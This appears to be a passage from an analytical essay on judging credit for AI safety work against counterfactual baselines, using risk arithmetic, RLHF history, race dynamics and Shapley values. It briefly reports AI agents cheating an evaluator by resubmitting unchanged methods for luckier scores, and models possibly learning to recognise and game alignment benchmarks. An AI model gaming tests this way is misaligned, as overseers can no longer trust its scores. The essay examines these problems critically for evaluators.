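The baseline here is measured on the untrained model, and the agents couldn't change it or see the test questions. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, so an agent couldn't earn credit by making a model too incompetent to misbehave. On an extra benchmark that the agents didn't know about, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

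Selection still inflated the reported gains, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the reported method was the best of roughly 150 for each fault. If all 150 had been equally good, with independent errors, the highest score would have been about 2.6 standard deviations too high. The team therefore also used a test that played no part in choosing the method, in which an AI auditor talked to the model and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models still did better in almost every case. The team also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, including some in which the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score.

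The result looks different against other baselines. The agents' best methods outperformed the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the agents could revise their methods for up to 48 hours, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

In another experiment, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the resulting model's safety scores approached those of the version Anthropic released. The agent improved on the early version but did not outperform Anthropic's usual methods. Its contribution was to get close to their results with only about 2,400 training examples.

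### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Comparing a new model with last year's model is less informative, because the new one is usually more capable in every respect. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to.

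An evaluator can estimate how much of a gain would have happened without work aimed specifically at safety. Suppose that among earlier models, truthfulness rose by 5 points for every 4-point rise in general capability. A new model gains 8 points in capability and 12 in truthfulness. The trend predicts 10 of the 12 points, so the company might credit the other 2 to its safety work.

Users still benefit from all 12 points, since a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. The correction only affects what gets credit for them, and it can go too far. Companies that spend the most on computing power may also do the most safety training. If so, the trend already includes some of the effect of that training, and the 2 points are an underestimate. Testing one model before and after safety training avoids this problem.

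A gain beyond the trend may also be less useful than it looks. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks (Cotra 2026, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Ren and colleagues' correction can't detect this, because a model that learns to recognise the test will also score above the trend.

### When a model is safe because it is weak

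A model can pose little risk for reasons unrelated to safety work. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes separate claims about what the company's models could do covertly, whether they are misaligned (pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

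The difference matters for what happens next. As a rough model, suppose that

risk = chance the model could cause a catastrophe × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

The table applies this to two invented models that receive the same alignment training and have the same safeguards.

| | Weak model | Capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Could cause a catastrophe | 1% | 80% |
| Would try, after alignment training | 20% | 20% |
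| Safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 8% |
| Risk without the training, if 40% would try | 0.2% | 16% |

The training halves the risk in both cases, but it lowers the weak model's risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and that model's low total risk is almost no evidence that the training works. A company that credited its low risk to training and safeguards would badly underestimate the risk when it built the second model.

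METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The limited abilities of current AI models may not keep the risk of catastrophe low for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again agreed that this risk was low for the July models. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

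### Using one baseline for benefits and harms

Most chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help researchers move on to harder alignment problems. Critics say RLHF mainly made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied to them in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

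Christiano argues that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income in its early years. He says it became more important later, when it was increasingly "overdetermined" that somebody would have developed it. One reader objected that if others would have developed it anyway, Christiano's work had no net effect. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that most science and engineering has mainly this kind of effect.

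Both are partly right. If the method would have arrived anyway, the early work gets credit and blame only for the time it saved. Suppose each year of earlier arrival brings 10 units of benefit to safety research and does 6 units of harm by speeding up AI. The total depends on when others would have developed the method.

| | Years saved, for the benefits | Years saved, for the harms | Net effect |
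|---|---|---|---|
| Others would have taken 5 more years | 5 | 5 | +20 |
| Others would have taken 6 more months | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| A supporter who mixes the two | 5 | 0.5 | +47 |
| A critic who mixes the two | 0.5 | 5 | −25 |

The last two rows are wrong, because the same method can't have been five years away for one purpose and six months away for the other. A shorter delay reduces both effects without changing which is larger. Christiano's case doesn't depend on this error, because he argues that the harm per year was lower in the early period, when chatbots earned little, which is consistent with using one date for both effects.

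The discussion under the essay shows how hard that date is to establish. Oliver Habryka, one of Christiano's critics, thought RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good examples of dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Readers found a comparison between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, trained without it, but the two may also have learned from different data. A later comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which behaved so badly that the commenter considered it commercially unviable. Sydney had apparently been trained with the next best method after RLHF, but this was someone's guess.

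Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That guess depends on what RLHF adds to a chatbot, which a controlled test could have settled, but also on when another company would have developed RLHF, which the test would not have shown.

### Whether a careful company should build what others would build

People often use the same reasoning to defend a company that builds dangerous technology. They argue that other companies will soon build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to be among the leaders, where it can study the most advanced models and its success may push rivals to take similar precautions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially (Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

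Invented figures can illustrate what the argument requires. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, one of five rivals will build the first dangerous system, and that system will carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the company takes part, it has a 50% chance of being first, and its system would carry a 10% risk.

| The careful company's decision | Effect on other developers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
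| Stays out | none | 20% |
| Takes part | none | 15% |
| Takes part | rivals copy its precautions, cutting their risk to 16% | 13% |
| Takes part | a faster race adds 8 points to everyone's risk, including its own | 23% |

Taking part is harmful if the faster race adds more than 5 points. The last three rows differ only in how the company's presence changes what everyone does, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed out.

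Some common criticisms don't settle whether a careful company lowers the total risk by taking part. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". In the second row of the table, the careful company is also the most likely to cause a catastrophe, contributing 5 of the 15 points compared with 2 for each of its five rivals, but the total is still lower than if it had stayed out.

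In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the claim that one country or company must build such systems first, because he thinks none of them is prepared to do so safely. In the example, the careful company's own risk would then also be close to 20%, so its participation would achieve almost nothing even if it didn't speed up the race. Bengio also writes that companies' safety efforts "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race".

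That last claim also relies on a comparison with a race nobody can observe, in which the companies had no safety staff. Bengio's advice that those staff should leave relies on the same comparison. If they leave, the companies will hire replacements, so the effect of leaving depends on how much less careful the replacements are and how much the leavers achieve elsewhere. Bengio accepts that staff inside the companies have access to far more information and resources. He also has an interest in their leaving, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to recruit them.

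*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared in November 2026 just before Anthropic went public, accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop a commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

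Readers can judge much of this without a counterfactual. Anyone can compare a company's old promises with its new ones, and a misleading claim is misleading whatever rivals would have done. The statement needs a baseline only if readers take it to mean that the world would be safer without Anthropic. The signatories probably disagree about that, since they include both Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, and leaders of groups that campaign to pause it.

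A company can also change what its rivals do, and then cite their behaviour as its reason for continuing. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and it soon became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to weaken them again.

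Some evidence suggests that the pace is not fixed. Cotra notes that after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing a form of training to improve safety. This is evidence against the assumption that rivals will pull ahead of any company that slows down, though it doesn't show what either company would have done if the other had left the field.

The assumption could also be self-fulfilling. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work as safe as possible. If everyone at every company reasons this way, no company slows down, and nobody finds out whether the others would have slowed down too if one had.

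### What funders learn from the people they pay

Foundations and private donors who pay for safety work face a smaller version of the same question. Money given to a good project achieves nothing extra if another donor was about to pay for it. A funder might estimate the effect of a grant as

chance that nobody else would have paid × (value of the project − value of what its staff would otherwise have done)

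Suppose a project is worth 100 units, there is a 40% chance that no other donor would have paid for it, and its staff would otherwise have done work worth 30 units. The grant's expected effect is 0.4 × (100 − 30), or 28 units. If another donor would have paid, the grant frees that donor's money. If the donor spends it on work worth 20 units, this adds 0.6 × 20, or 12 units, for a total of 40 units.

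The funder can see what the project produced, but the other figures are guesses, and much of the information behind them comes from the recipient. For example, in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR tells its supporters that their backing "makes it possible" to study the risks of AI empirically. METR also judges that periodic assessments of a whole company, which it had just tried, look much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessments of one model at its public release.

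METR is well placed to describe its own work, and the second judgement may well be correct. But METR can't observe what it would have done with less money, or whether another donor would have stepped in. It also benefits if supporters believe their money was decisive. Even an honest recipient could easily be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial had worked both with and without AI and still misjudged which was faster, while a grant recipient has only experienced what happened with the grant.

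Funders could get better evidence of whether their money was necessary by following projects that narrowly missed a grant and counting how many went ahead anyway. Aspelund and Russo used this approach with conservation contracts. The value of the research would still be a matter of judgement, and a foundation that makes a few dozen grants a year would have few cases to compare.

### Dividing credit between contributors

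Credit can be overstated even when the counterfactual is known perfectly. Suppose a funder and a research team create a safety test that prevents 100 units of harm, and the test would not exist if either had been absent. Each can truthfully claim that its contribution prevented 100 units of harm. If a company adds both claims to estimate the value of safety work, it will count 200 units.

Christiano raised a related complaint about Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of investment. He argued that if people assigned effects of that size to every important event, such as Google's decisions or the training of GPT-3, the effects would add up to far more than the total they were supposed to explain. A later comment in the same discussion corrected this by noting that when causes are independent, their variances add up. If 100 independent events could each have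 moved investment up or down by $10 billion, the standard deviation of the total is only $100 billion (√(100 × 10²)), although the individual effects add up to $1,000 billion. The individual effects can therefore add up to more than the total without anyone having exaggerated.

Game theory offers a way to divide credit so that it does add up, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is its average addition over every possible order. Write *v* for the value that a given group would produce alone, with ∅ for nobody. With two contributors A and B, the value for A is

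½ × [*v*(A) − *v*(∅)] + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

In the example, neither the funder nor the team produces anything alone. Whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 100, so each receives ½ × 0 + ½ × 100, or 50.

The method also handles the opposite case. Suppose two teams independently create the same test, and either team alone would have prevented the 100 units of harm. Removing one team changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, although the test was clearly valuable. Under the method, the first team to arrive adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so averaging over both orders again gives each team 50.

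A fair division of credit is not always a good guide to decisions. Suppose the funder could spend its money on another project worth 70, while the team has nothing else to do. If the funder compared its Shapley value of 50 with 70, it would leave, and the world would lose 100 to gain 70. If it used its counterfactual impact of 100 instead, it would correctly stay. But if the team also had an alternative worth 70, the two could produce 140 if both left. Counterfactual reasoning would keep them both in place, because leaving alone would replace 100 with 70. Comparing Shapley values with 70 would lead them to the better outcome, but only if both left.

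Shapley values also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If the research team splits into a data group and an analysis group, both necessary, each of the three contributors now gets a third of the credit. The team's combined share rises from half to two-thirds, although it has done the same work. A team that could choose how to describe itself would have some control over its score.

The most serious gap is in *v*(∅), again the baseline, because Shapley's method divides a total fairly but someone has to estimate that total first. Suppose better models or other people's work would have prevented 60 of the 100 units anyway. The funder and the team then added 40 between them and should receive 20 each. If they assume that nothing would have happened without them, they will receive 50 each, which is two and a half times too much, and the shares will still add up to 100.

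### When safety credit permits more risk

Many exaggerated safety claims only waste money, like a poorly aimed subsidy. A claim does more damage when someone uses it to justify taking a risk, as companies use carbon offsets to justify emissions.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it believes the risk of catastrophe is at most 1%. It estimates that its safeguards remove 80% of the risk, so it accepts a model that would carry a 5% risk without them. If the safeguards really remove only 40%, the actual risk is 3%. In general,

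actual risk = limit × (1 − real reduction) ÷ (1 − claimed reduction)

If the company's estimate had been accurate, the risk would have been 1%, the same as if it had released a weaker model with a 1% risk and no safeguards, because it used the whole reduction to release a more dangerous model. Carbon credits that represent real reductions have the same limitation under an emissions cap. If the company instead held the model to the 1% limit before counting the safeguards, even safeguards that worked less well than estimated would reduce the risk to 0.6%. The company would have to release a less capable model, which may be a serious drawback if a rival's model is more dangerous.

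The same danger arises in plans to have AI systems do alignment research. A company would use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe, then build the next one if the evidence looked good enough. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage it. The company would then wrongly believe the new system was safe. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on faults that existing benchmarks can measure, but much alignment research has no such test, so a wrong estimate is harder to catch before someone relies on it.

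Credit can also permit risk less formally. If investors and engineers choose a company because of its reputation for safety, that reputation helps the company build more powerful models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes both the risks from its models and the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. There is nothing wrong with publishing both, but if the company accepted a more dangerous model because of those benefits, it would be weighing a measurable increase in danger against a reduction that depends on what its rivals would have done without it. An outside auditor could test the model and its safeguards but could not check the size of that reduction.
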